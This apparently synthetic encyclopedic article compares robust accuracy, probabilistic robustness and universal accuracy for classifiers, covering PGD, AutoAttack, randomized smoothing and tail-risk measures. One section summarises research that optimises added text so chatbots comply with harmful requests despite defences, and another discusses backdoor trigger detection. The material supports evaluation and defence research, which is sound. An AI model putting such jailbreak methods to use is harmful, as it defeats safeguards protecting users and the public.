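# Probabilistic robustness compared with robust accuracy, and its use in building universal adversarial attacks

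## Three ways to count a classifier's failures

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a machine-learning model still answers correctly when its input changes at random within a small limit. Robust accuracy, which is older and more widely used, is stricter because it counts an input as safe only if no change within the limit causes an error. It comes from security research, where an attacker looks for the worst change available, while probabilistic robustness comes mainly from research on reliability, where the changes are accidents such as sensor noise. In 2026, researchers also used probabilistic robustness to guide the design of universal perturbations, which are single changes that an attacker fixes in advance and adds to every input. All of these approaches consider a model's errors on slightly altered inputs, but they add up those errors differently.

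### Classifiers, budgets and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. The input might be a photograph, stored as a row of pixel brightness values, and the labels might include cat, dog and truck. A neural network computes a score (a logit) for each label and predicts the label with the highest score. Here $h(x)$ is the prediction on input $x$, and $y$ is the true label. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs for which $h(x) = y$.

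A perturbation $\delta$ is a list of numbers, one for each number in $x$, that is added to $x$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ caps its size, as measured by a norm. The $L_\infty$ norm of $\delta$ is its largest entry, ignoring sign, so an $L_\infty$ budget permits a tiny change to every pixel at once. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of $\delta$. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each image holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A common $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps in an image file. A perturbation that shifts every number by that much has an $L_\infty$ size of about 0.03 and an $L_2$ size of about 1.74. A robustness figure therefore means little without its norm and budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the norm part of the definition for this reason, while acknowledging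 that neither norm is a perfect model of human perception.

An adversarial example is an altered input $x + \delta$, with $\delta$ inside the budget, that the classifier gets wrong. The standard way to look for one is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's scores turn against the true label. One step is

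$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big).$$

The attacker starts at the input or at a random point within the budget around it. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each number in the input to raise the loss. The attacker moves every number by a small step $\alpha$ in that direction, and the projection $\Pi$ then brings any number outside the budget back to the limit. The attacker repeats this, often for ten or twenty steps. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel that starts at its original value and always moves upward reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection keeps it there.

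PGD can stop at a point that is bad for the classifier but not the worst. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. They also used PGD for defence in adversarial training, where the network learns from adversarial examples made against its current state instead of from the plain images.

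### Robust accuracy: the worst change for each input

Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that produces inputs and their labels (in practice, a test set), and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)=y]\Big].$$

Robust accuracy takes the minimum over perturbations for each input, then averages over inputs. A single perturbation that causes a misclassification reduces an input's contribution from 1 to 0, and finding more of them doesn't change the score.

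Nobody can evaluate that minimum by trying every perturbation, so researchers bound it from above or below. An attack gives an upper bound, because an input that survives PGD may still have an adversarial example that PGD missed. A verification method gives a lower bound, because it counts only the inputs for which it can prove that no adversarial example exists. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) distinguishes true robust accuracy from empirical robust accuracy, and notes that methods able to settle every case can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The usual practice, as Zhao (2025) describes it in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, is to run strong attacks on a test set and report the accuracy that remains, so most published robust accuracies are upper bounds.

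### Probabilistic robustness: the share of changes that do no harm

To replace the worst case by a probability, one needs a perturbation distribution $\omega$, a rule for drawing random perturbations that never leave the budget. Uniform noise is a common choice. The local probabilistic robustness of an input is

$$PR(x) = \mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[h(x+\delta)=y\big].$$

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, trace probabilistic robustness to Webb and colleagues, who in 2018 used its complement, the probability of failure. Webb and colleagues subtract the true label's score from the highest score among the wrong labels and record a failure if the result is zero or more, so a tie counts as a failure. Zhao interprets $PR(x)$ as the share of correct answers in an endless run of independent random perturbations. It is often described as the proportion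 of the region around $x$ that is free of adversarial examples, which is accurate when $\omega$ is uniform but imprecise otherwise.

Two summaries for a whole classifier follow. Mean probabilistic robustness averages over inputs:

$$\text{mean } PR = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[PR(x)\big].$$

Zhao's name for this kind of average is total statistical robustness. In practice both levels are estimates from random draws.

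Tolerance accuracy instead sets a pass mark. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, choose a tolerance $\rho$, say 0.01, and count the inputs that stay correct under at least a share $1-\rho$ of the random perturbations:

$$\text{tolerance accuracy}(\rho) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[PR(x)\ge 1-\rho\big].$$

Tolerance accuracy at $\rho = 0$ is close to robust accuracy but not identical to it. If the adversarial examples around $x$ are so sparse that a random draw has zero probability of hitting one, $PR(x)$ still equals 1. Such an input fails under robust accuracy but passes under tolerance accuracy at every tolerance.

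### Universal accuracy: the worst change for everyone

Robust accuracy assumes that the attacker tailors a perturbation to each input, whereas a universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ applied to every input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) introduced the idea in *Universal adversarial perturbations*. They required the perturbation to stay within a norm limit and to change the classifier's prediction on at least a chosen share of the data. For each of six image classifiers, they found a barely visible perturbation that changed the prediction on between 77.8% and 93.7% of images that were not used to compute it.

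Write $A(\delta) = \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[h(x+\delta)=y]$ for the accuracy that is left when everyone gets the same $\delta$. Universal accuracy is the lowest value it can take (strictly, an infimum):

$$\text{universal accuracy} = \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} A(\delta).$$

The formula reverses the order of operations in robust accuracy, taking the minimum of an average instead of the average of minimums. Xu and Singh (2024) draw the same contrast for training in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*. The usual training objective averages the maximum loss for each input, while the universal objective is the maximum of an average loss. The universal problem is harder to optimise because it can't be split into a separate small problem for each input.

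The order also matters in complexity theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) studies backdoor triggers, which are closely related to universal perturbations because one pattern has to work across inputs. The question therefore has the form "is there a trigger such that for all inputs...". For triggers built from a finite alphabet, Wurm proves that detection is one level above robustness certification in the polynomial hierarchy, which ranks problems by how often "there is" and "for all" alternate. Unless that hierarchy collapses, no polynomial number of ordinary robustness checks can replace the search for a trigger.

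### Correct compared with what?

Every formula so far compares the prediction on the altered input with the true label. Robey and colleagues make this comparison, as do *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026). Other papers replace the true label with the prediction on the unaltered input. Zhao's $PR(x)$ is the probability that $h(x+\delta) = h(x)$, and *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) likewise treats robustness as an output that does not change. Xu and Singh use the true label for single-input perturbations and the original prediction for universal ones in the same paper.

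The conventions agree on every input that the classifier labels correctly without perturbation, but they can differ completely on the others. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog" under every perturbation, including none, the photograph has a $PR$ of 0 measured against the true label and 1 measured against the original prediction. For universal perturbations, the error rate and the fooling rate differ in the same way: the error rate is the share of predictions that don't match the true label, and the fooling rate is the share that change. A zero perturbation has a fooling rate of 0% on any network, but an error rate of 30% on a network with 70% clean accuracy.

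Measures also differ in which inputs they average over. *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), uses the true label but computes mean $PR$ and tolerance accuracy only over inputs that the classifier gets right without any perturbation. It computes robust accuracy over all test inputs. This difference changes the results considerably. For a CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training with PGD, *PRBench* lists a tolerance accuracy of 98.01% at $\rho = 0.01$, while Robey and colleagues report 82.32% for theirs at nearly the same budget. Most of that gap seems to come from the choice of inputs, since the *PRBench* network has a clean accuracy of 83.83%, and 98.01% of 83.83% is 82.2%.

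The *PRBench* team calls Robey and colleagues' choice a potential inconsistency because an input that stays "robustly wrong" is not robust. That is true, but a formula based on the true label already gives such an input no credit. The objection would apply to a formula based on the original prediction. The remaining disagreement is about which inputs belong in the denominator. The definitions and proof below use the true label and average over all inputs.

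### Four inputs, five perturbations

Suppose the test set has four inputs and the budget contains only five perturbations, all equally likely under $\omega$. Let $\delta_5$ be no change. A tick marks a correct prediction and a cross marks an error.

| | $\delta_1$ | $\delta_2$ | $\delta_3$ | $\delta_4$ | $\delta_5$ | $PR(x)$ | Correct under all five? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.8 | No |
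| Input 2 | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.6 | No |
| Input 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 0.8 | No |
| Input 4 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 1.0 | Yes |
| Accuracy $A(\delta)$ | 50% | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | Mean: 80% | Share: 25% |

Clean accuracy is 100%. Robust accuracy is 25%, since only input 4 is classified correctly under every perturbation. An attack that missed $\delta_3$ would have reported 50%. Universal accuracy is also 50%, because $\delta_1$ is the most damaging shared perturbation and inputs 3 and 4 are still classified correctly under it. Mean $PR$ is 80%, since sixteen of the twenty cells hold a tick. At a tolerance of $\rho = 0.2$ an input needs a $PR$ of at least 0.8, which inputs 1, 3 and 4 have, so tolerance accuracy is 75%. Tolerance accuracy depends heavily on $\rho$, dropping to 25% at $\rho = 0.1$ and reaching 100% at $\rho = 0.4$.

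The table also separates two meanings of "population". *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which uses probabilistic robustness to build attacks on network intrusion detectors, calls it a "population-level" measure and therefore a natural fit for universal perturbations. But $PR(x)$ describes a population of perturbations around one input (a row of the table), while a universal perturbation acts on a population of inputs (a column), a difference the paper itself notes. A low $PR(x)$ in one row gives no information about any other row. Only mean $PR$ covers both populations, and it averages over them together. If all four crosses were in the column for $\delta_1$, universal accuracy would fall to zero, and if they were all in the row for input 2, it would rise to 75%, but mean $PR$ would be 80% in both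 cases.

### Why the three numbers always come in the same order

In the table, robust accuracy (25%) is below universal accuracy (50%), which is below mean $PR$ (80%). This is no accident of the example. For every classifier, and every perturbation distribution that stays within the budget and does not depend on the input,

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{universal accuracy} \;\le\; \text{mean } PR.$$

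Wang and colleagues prove both inequalities in the course of a more general result, and the argument is short.

For the left-hand inequality, let $\delta_0$ be any perturbation in the budget. An input that is classified correctly under every perturbation is classified correctly under $\delta_0$, so robust accuracy is at most $A(\delta_0)$. Since this is true for every $\delta_0$, robust accuracy is also at most the lowest value of $A$, which is universal accuracy.

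The right-hand inequality comes from swapping two averages:

$$\text{mean } PR = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)=y] = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbf{1}[h(x+\delta)=y] = \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[A(\delta)\big].$$

In the table, this means counting the ticks by column instead of by row. The row values 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 average to 80%, as do the column values 50%, 75%, 75%, 100% and 100%. Mean $PR$ is therefore the average accuracy under a shared perturbation drawn at random. No value of $A(\delta)$ is below universal accuracy, so mean $PR$ cannot be below it either.

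Since mean $PR$ is also the average of $A(\delta)$ over the perturbations in the budget, at least one of them has $A(\delta) \le$ mean $PR$. Used as a universal perturbation, it causes an error rate of at least $1 -$ mean $PR$. In the table, this lower bound is 20%, and $\delta_1$ causes an error rate of 50%.

The guarantee can be weak for a real network. Robey and colleagues tested an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier with 100 uniform random perturbations per image and found an average accuracy of 91.31%. Taken at face value, that means some shared perturbation causes at least 8.69% errors, but the network already makes 5.62% errors with no perturbation. The same network has 1.25% accuracy against PGD, so the ordering alone leaves a very wide range for universal accuracy. The proof also doesn't give an attacker a good method. It shows that a perturbation at least as bad as the average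 exists, but the only search it suggests is to draw shared perturbations at random and keep the worst.

Xu and Singh define measures that lie between robust and universal accuracy. They call a perturbation $k$-common if it fools at least $k$ inputs, and let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each input, but only from the $k$-common ones. Their theorem bounds the universal loss by a chain of these restricted losses, which grow as $k$ shrinks. In the table, $\delta_1$ is the only 2-common perturbation. With error rate as the loss, restricting the attacker to $\delta_1$ gives 50%, the same as the universal error rate. With $k = 1$, the attacker can also use $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, and the error rate rises to 75%, which is one minus robust accuracy.

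Universal accuracy is guaranteed not to exceed mean $PR$ only when $\omega$ does not depend on the input. In Wang and colleagues' examples, constant background vibration or temperature drift affects all of a camera's images alike, whereas sensor noise may grow in the dark regions of a picture, and motion blur depends on how fast the object moves. With input-dependent noise, the order of averaging over inputs and perturbations can no longer be swapped, and universal accuracy can exceed mean $PR$. Suppose the noise in the table is always $\delta_1$ for input 1, $\delta_2$ for input 2 and $\delta_3$ for input 3. Mean $PR$ is then 25%, while universal accuracy is still 50%. Robust accuracy still cannot exceed mean $PR$, because an input that is safe under every perturbation in the budget has a $PR$ of 1 under any distribution within that budget.

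## The case for worst-case robust accuracy

Robust accuracy counts an input as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every allowed perturbation. This seems harsh if perturbations are random, but much less so if an attacker chooses them. A spammer who finds a wording that gets past a filter will keep sending it, so it doesn't help the filter's owner that a random edit would almost never have produced that wording. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide for researchers who test defences, gives spam filters, malware detectors and ad-blockers as examples of systems that face such attackers.

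In their guide, they ask that every defence start from a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The budget $\varepsilon$ is one part of it. Following Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, they assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except a small replaceable secret, such as a key or freshly drawn random numbers. Mądry and colleagues point out that if a network's loss is small under the worst perturbation the threat model allows, it is small under all allowed perturbations, so no allowed attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

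Carlini and colleagues also recommend worst-case analysis where there is no attacker. Suppose one system fails once in a billion random draws and another never fails. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the difference, whereas a deliberate search for failures might find it. (Engineers concerned with reliability may answer that they can live with one failure in a billion.)

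The drawback of robust accuracy is that it doesn't measure how many of the perturbations around an input fool the model. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) therefore also reports adversarial sparsity, which reflects how hard it is to find a successful perturbation when the attacker can only search in some directions. Defences that earlier attacks had already broken still differed in sparsity. A network trained with Mixup, which blends pairs of training images, had a sparsity of 0.157, and one trained with Cutout, which blanks out patches of images, had 0.225.

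For security, the rarity of bad points helps only if it stops an attacker from finding one, and an attacker who follows gradients isn't searching at random. The objection that bad points are rare also applies less to published robust accuracy figures than to the definition of robust accuracy, because a bad point that no search can find doesn't lower the figures. Mądry and colleagues compare this with cryptography, which also considers only attackers with limited computing power. However, the figures then depend on how good the search was.

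### Why attacks overstate robustness

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows how easily PGD can fail. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network assigns to the true label. When $p_y$ is extremely close to 1, the computer rounds this gradient to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 can cause this without changing any of its predictions. In one published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant, PGD estimated the network's robustness much more accurately.

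They propose a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. Let $t$ be the true label's logit, $w$ the highest logit among the wrong labels, and $m_1$ and $m_3$ the highest and third-highest logits overall. The loss is

$$\text{DLR} = \frac{w - t}{m_1 - m_3}.$$

If the top three logits are 10, 7 and 5 and the true label's logit is 10, the loss is −3/5, or −0.6. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves the loss at −0.6. The loss is positive only when a wrong label has the highest logit.

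PGD's fixed step size is another weakness. Croce and Hein's replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far.

AutoAttack combines four attacks: Auto-PGD with each of the two losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision; and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. The user has no settings to tune. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, and in all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. For 13 models the drop was more than 10%.

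Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for new defences, not the ultimate attack. Carlini and colleagues had already explained why no fixed set of attacks could adequately test every new defence. Existing attacks suit existing defences, so a new defence may block them by distorting the gradients (gradient masking) without removing any adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues therefore want evaluators to design adaptive attacks for each defence.

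### The leading scores

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that evaluates networks with AutoAttack and also lists the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has achieved. It excludes networks that use randomness or run an optimisation loop when they predict, since both can obstruct an attack. Its maintainers invite better attacks on the networks it lists. A selection of its results for $L_\infty$ perturbations of 8/255 shows how much the lowest known accuracy can differ from the AutoAttack result.

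| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, the same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, stable neural ODE | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| CIFAR-10, k-winners-take-all | 79.28% | 18.50% | 7.40% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
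| CIFAR-100, *Better Diffusion Models* | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, the same network with MeanSparse | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the leading CIFAR-10 network with 300 million synthetic images. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' original method has 44.04% robust accuracy. MeanSparse adds an operator to an already robust network. It seemed to gain 1.57 points on CIFAR-10 against AutoAttack, but an attack that used an approximate gradient for the new operator left the network slightly behind the unmodified one. The CIFAR-100 leaderboard shows the same reversal.

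These scores have held for some time. Bunzel noted in *VanillaBench* (July 2026) that RobustBench's newest entry dated from 2024. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection tested at 4/255, Bunzel gives a top AutoAttack score of 62.12%. That network also uses MeanSparse, so its true robust accuracy may well be lower. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images.

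*DIGN* (2026) adapts existing robust networks using noise and reaches 76.11% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 2.4 points above the leaderboard's best and 29 points above a network of the same width without the adaptation. After MeanSparse, it would be unwise to treat the lead over the leaderboard as settled before someone has built an attack for this defence.

Robustness also lowers clean accuracy. Bunzel compared RobustBench's 186 networks with ordinarily trained ones. Where an exact architecture match was available, the robust networks' accuracy on unaltered images was lower by an average of 7.92 points on CIFAR-10 (at 8/255), 13.96 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet. The best recent networks lose less on CIFAR-10, where the ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy. The loss may be acceptable for a malware detector under constant attack, but it is large for a camera that faces no attacker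 and only has to cope with bad weather. This is an objection to training for robust accuracy, not to measuring it.

The norm budget may also not describe any real attacker. Carlini and colleagues concede that threat models based on norms are "highly limited". Someone disguising malware, for example, can make large changes as long as the program still works. They still defend testing with a norm budget, because a model that fails the test is almost certainly vulnerable to realistic attacks, although passing doesn't imply that it is safe from them.

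Bartoldson and colleagues also found a problem with images inside the perturbation budget. In a small study, they showed people the images that AutoAttack had produced against their best network, and estimated that about 10% no longer fitted their original labels. A network that agreed with human judgement on those images would be marked wrong. Their scaling laws, which predict robustness from network size and from the amount and quality of training data, also level off near 90%. Reaching that level by scale alone would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. So 100% is the wrong target on this benchmark, and the leading network's 73.71% is closer to human performance than it looks.

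### From noise to a guarantee

Certification gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, and an attack such as AutoAttack gives an upper bound. For one older CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, these bounds are 32.24% and 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

Proofs of that kind are hard to extend to large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids this difficulty by certifying a different classifier built from the network. The base classifier $f$ can be any classifier, preferably one trained on noisy images. The smoothed classifier $g$ outputs the label that $f$ is most likely to predict when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every number in the input. Running $f$ on many noisy copies of the input and recording its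 predictions gives an estimate of this label.

Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top label and $p_B$ an upper bound on the probability of any other. Then $g$ gives the same label for every perturbation with an $L_2$ norm below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5) = 0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.989) \approx 2.29$. If we know only that the other labels share the remaining probability, we can set $p_B = 1 - p_A$, and the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

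The proof asks how badly an attacker could do damage knowing only $p_A$. Moving the input by $\delta$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, but the old and new clouds overlap, so the top label can't lose its support all at once. Cohen and colleagues show that the base classifier that loses support fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. For that classifier the top label's probability falls to

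$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

and the label is safe as long as this is above one half. Since such a classifier is possible, no method that knows only the class probabilities can certify a larger radius.

For example, suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and a first batch of 100 noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image picks out "cat" as the likely top label. If $f$ then returns "cat" for 99,000 of a second batch of 100,000 copies, $p_A$ is about 0.989 after allowing for sampling error at 99.9% confidence, and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.15. An attacker who moves the image by 0.5 can reduce the probability of "cat" to 90% at worst, and one who moves it by 1.0 can reduce it to 61%. The probability could reach 50% only at a distance of about 1.15. This radius covers any $L_\infty$ change of up to about 5/255 per number, which is less than the usual 8/255.

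The input to this calculation, $p_A$, is the same sort of quantity as $PR(x)$, although Gaussian noise has no fixed budget. The calculation thus turns a probability of withstanding noise into a worst-case guarantee, but only for $g$. The base classifier $f$ may still have adversarial examples well inside the radius, and the certificate does not cover $f$ when it is deployed without smoothing.

Smoothing also needs a lot of computation. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies agree, the certified radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$. In their 2019 experiments, one smoothed ImageNet classifier had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. At a radius of 3.0, the best certified accuracy was 12%.

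### The worst case for language models

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two-sided approach to chatbots. The attacker adds text to a harmful request so that the model complies instead of refusing. Chen and colleagues used full knowledge of each defence and optimised the added text against the complete defended system. With most of the deterministic defences they tested, the model then refused almost none of the requests.

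Defences that randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it did far better, and the model still refused most requests. Chen and colleagues conclude that the randomness mostly hampered the attack's search, because they expect true robustness to be low when an attacker can add enough text to change what a request appears to mean. They therefore also computed lower bounds on robustness, by adapting randomized smoothing from pixels to words and word fragments. These certificates cover changes to only a handful of fragments, which leaves a wide gap between the robustness measured by attacks and the robustness that can be proved. They also caution that a defence scoring near zero can still be useful, since most real attackers know much less about the system than the attacker in their tests did.

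## The case for measuring the probability of failure

Fog, glare and a loose cable can alter what a camera records, but they aren't chosen to make the classifier fail. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue in *PRASS* that systems fed by sensors and satellite positioning mostly face such disturbances, and that their owners can usually accept some risk of error.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) put the argument in statistical terms in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, using the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network is unlikely to withstand every small change to its input, and one large enough to be useful is probably too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe to release. Knowing that some perturbation causes an error doesn't help much, because that is true of almost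 any such network. Webb and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of an error and compare it with the level of risk acceptable for the application.

Their definition covers more than noisy images. It needs a function $s(x)$ that is zero or more whenever the network violates some requirement, and a probability distribution $p$ over inputs. The measure is

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}\big[s(x)\ge 0\big].$$

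For a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from another aircraft, the inputs are positions and speeds, and a violation is advice that leads to a collision. For a classifier under random perturbations, the probability of a violation, $\mathcal{I}$, is $1 - PR(x)$.

### Setting a rate against a threshold

Safety engineers already work with failure rates. Zhao distinguishes systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, from systems that act only when called on, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For the first kind, engineers usually count failures per unit of time. For the second, they use the probability of failure per demand. Standards such as IEC 61508 set limits above zero according to how critical the system is, and regulators apply principles such as ALARP, which requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" rather than zero.

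Robust accuracy is hard to use for estimating how often a classifier will fail. If 30% of its inputs have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget, the classifier might fail every hour or once in a century, depending on how often those perturbations occur.

Probabilistic robustness suits a safety case because a failure probability can go into the calculation directly, although Zhao warns that safety is a property of whole systems, not of their individual components. Suppose a car's camera misses one obstacle in 500 and its radar misses one in 20. If the two fail independently, the car misses one obstacle in 10,000. If the same fog causes both to fail, the rate could be as high as one in 500. The analyst also has to choose perturbations that match operating conditions and decide which misclassifications are dangerous. Zhao acknowledges that nobody yet has a rigorous general method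 for using the network's estimates, with their uncertainties, to calculate the risk for the whole system.

### Two inputs that both count as "not robust"

Suppose one input fails under 1 in 20 random perturbations and another under 1 in 100 million. Neither counts towards robust accuracy, but if the system receives a randomly perturbed version of each 1,000 times a day, the first causes about 50 errors a day and the second about one every 270 years.

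Gaps of this size arise naturally in high dimensions. Take a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 numbers, and an $L_2$ budget $\varepsilon$. Suppose the boundary between the correct label and a wrong one is flat near the image. A random perturbation is nearly as long as the budget allows, but it points in an arbitrary direction, so very little of it carries the image towards the boundary. Robey and colleagues show that, when the number of dimensions $d$ is large, the share of perturbations that cross a boundary at distance $v$ is about

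$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{v\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the boundary is 1% of the budget away, about 29% of perturbations cross it. At 4.2% of the budget the share is 1%, and at 10% it is roughly 1 in 70 million. An attacker who moves straight towards the boundary succeeds easily in all three cases.

Webb and colleagues found a similar spread in a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had specified 500 properties for the network and shown by formal verification that it could violate 172 of them, but the verification did not measure how likely each violation was. Some of the violations had probabilities above about 3 in 10 million, high enough for plain random sampling to measure accurately. For eight others, ten billion random draws produced no violation, so their probabilities were probably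 at least a thousand times smaller.

Failure probability also varies between inputs to the same network. Webb and colleagues tracked images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, while they trained a network with a certified defence. The images began with very different failure probabilities and improved by different amounts, and one was still not robust at the end. The measurements also showed that the defence, which targeted perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, improved robustness at 0.2 as well, but that robustness at 0.3 started to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

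The probability of failure is most informative for inputs whose risk is near or above the acceptable limit. A safety engineer doesn't need to distinguish $10^{-30}$ from $10^{-100}$, since both are negligible.

### Between the average and the worst case

Mean probabilistic robustness treats every random perturbation alike, so a small group of very damaging ones can disappear in the average. Researchers have proposed several measures that give more weight to the bad end. They are easiest to compare on a list of losses. Suppose ten perturbations of one image are equally likely, and the network's losses on them are

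$$0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 0.2,\ 2,\ 3,\ 6.$$

The mean loss is 1.2 and the worst is 6.

Robey and colleagues extend their tolerance $\rho$ from errors to losses with the $\rho$-essential supremum, the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. At $\rho = 0.2$, two of the ten losses may exceed it, so it is 2. Financial analysts call the same quantity value-at-risk. It does not depend on how large the losses above it are, so if the largest loss were 60 instead of 6, it would still be 2.

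Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, is the average over the worst share $\rho$ of the losses. Here the worst 20% are 3 and 6, so CVaR is 4.5, and it would rise to 31.5 if the 6 became 60. An equivalent formula is

$$\text{CVaR} = \min_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{loss}-\alpha,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

At $\alpha = 2$, the two largest losses exceed $\alpha$ by 1 and 4. The average excess over all ten losses is 0.5, so the expression is again 2 + 0.5/0.2 = 4.5. It is convex in $\alpha$ for any network, so its minimum is easy to find. Robey and colleagues therefore train with CVaR instead of the $\rho$-essential supremum, which is neither convex nor smooth. For each training image, they draw 20 random perturbations, adjust $\alpha$, and update the network to reduce the losses above $\alpha$.

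In *PRASS*, Zhang and colleagues object that CVaR discards the rest of the distribution. They use entropic value-at-risk, or EVaR:

$$\text{EVaR} = \inf_{\zeta>0}\ \frac{1}{\zeta}\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\zeta\,\cdot\,\text{loss}}\big]}{\rho}\right).$$

Every loss contributes to EVaR, but the exponential gives large losses far more weight. EVaR is never below CVaR at the same $\rho$, so it is the more cautious choice.

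Rice, Bair and colleagues, in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a family of norms instead of a tail. They raise each loss to a power $q$, take the average, and then take the $q$-th root:

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\text{loss}^{\,q}\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

At $q = 1$ this is the mean loss. As $q$ grows, the largest loss dominates, and for a smooth loss the limit is the worst-case loss.

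| Measure | Value for the ten losses |
|---|---|
| Mean loss ($q = 1$) | 1.2 |
| $\rho$-essential supremum, $\rho = 0.2$ | 2 |
| Norm with $q = 2$ | 2.22 |
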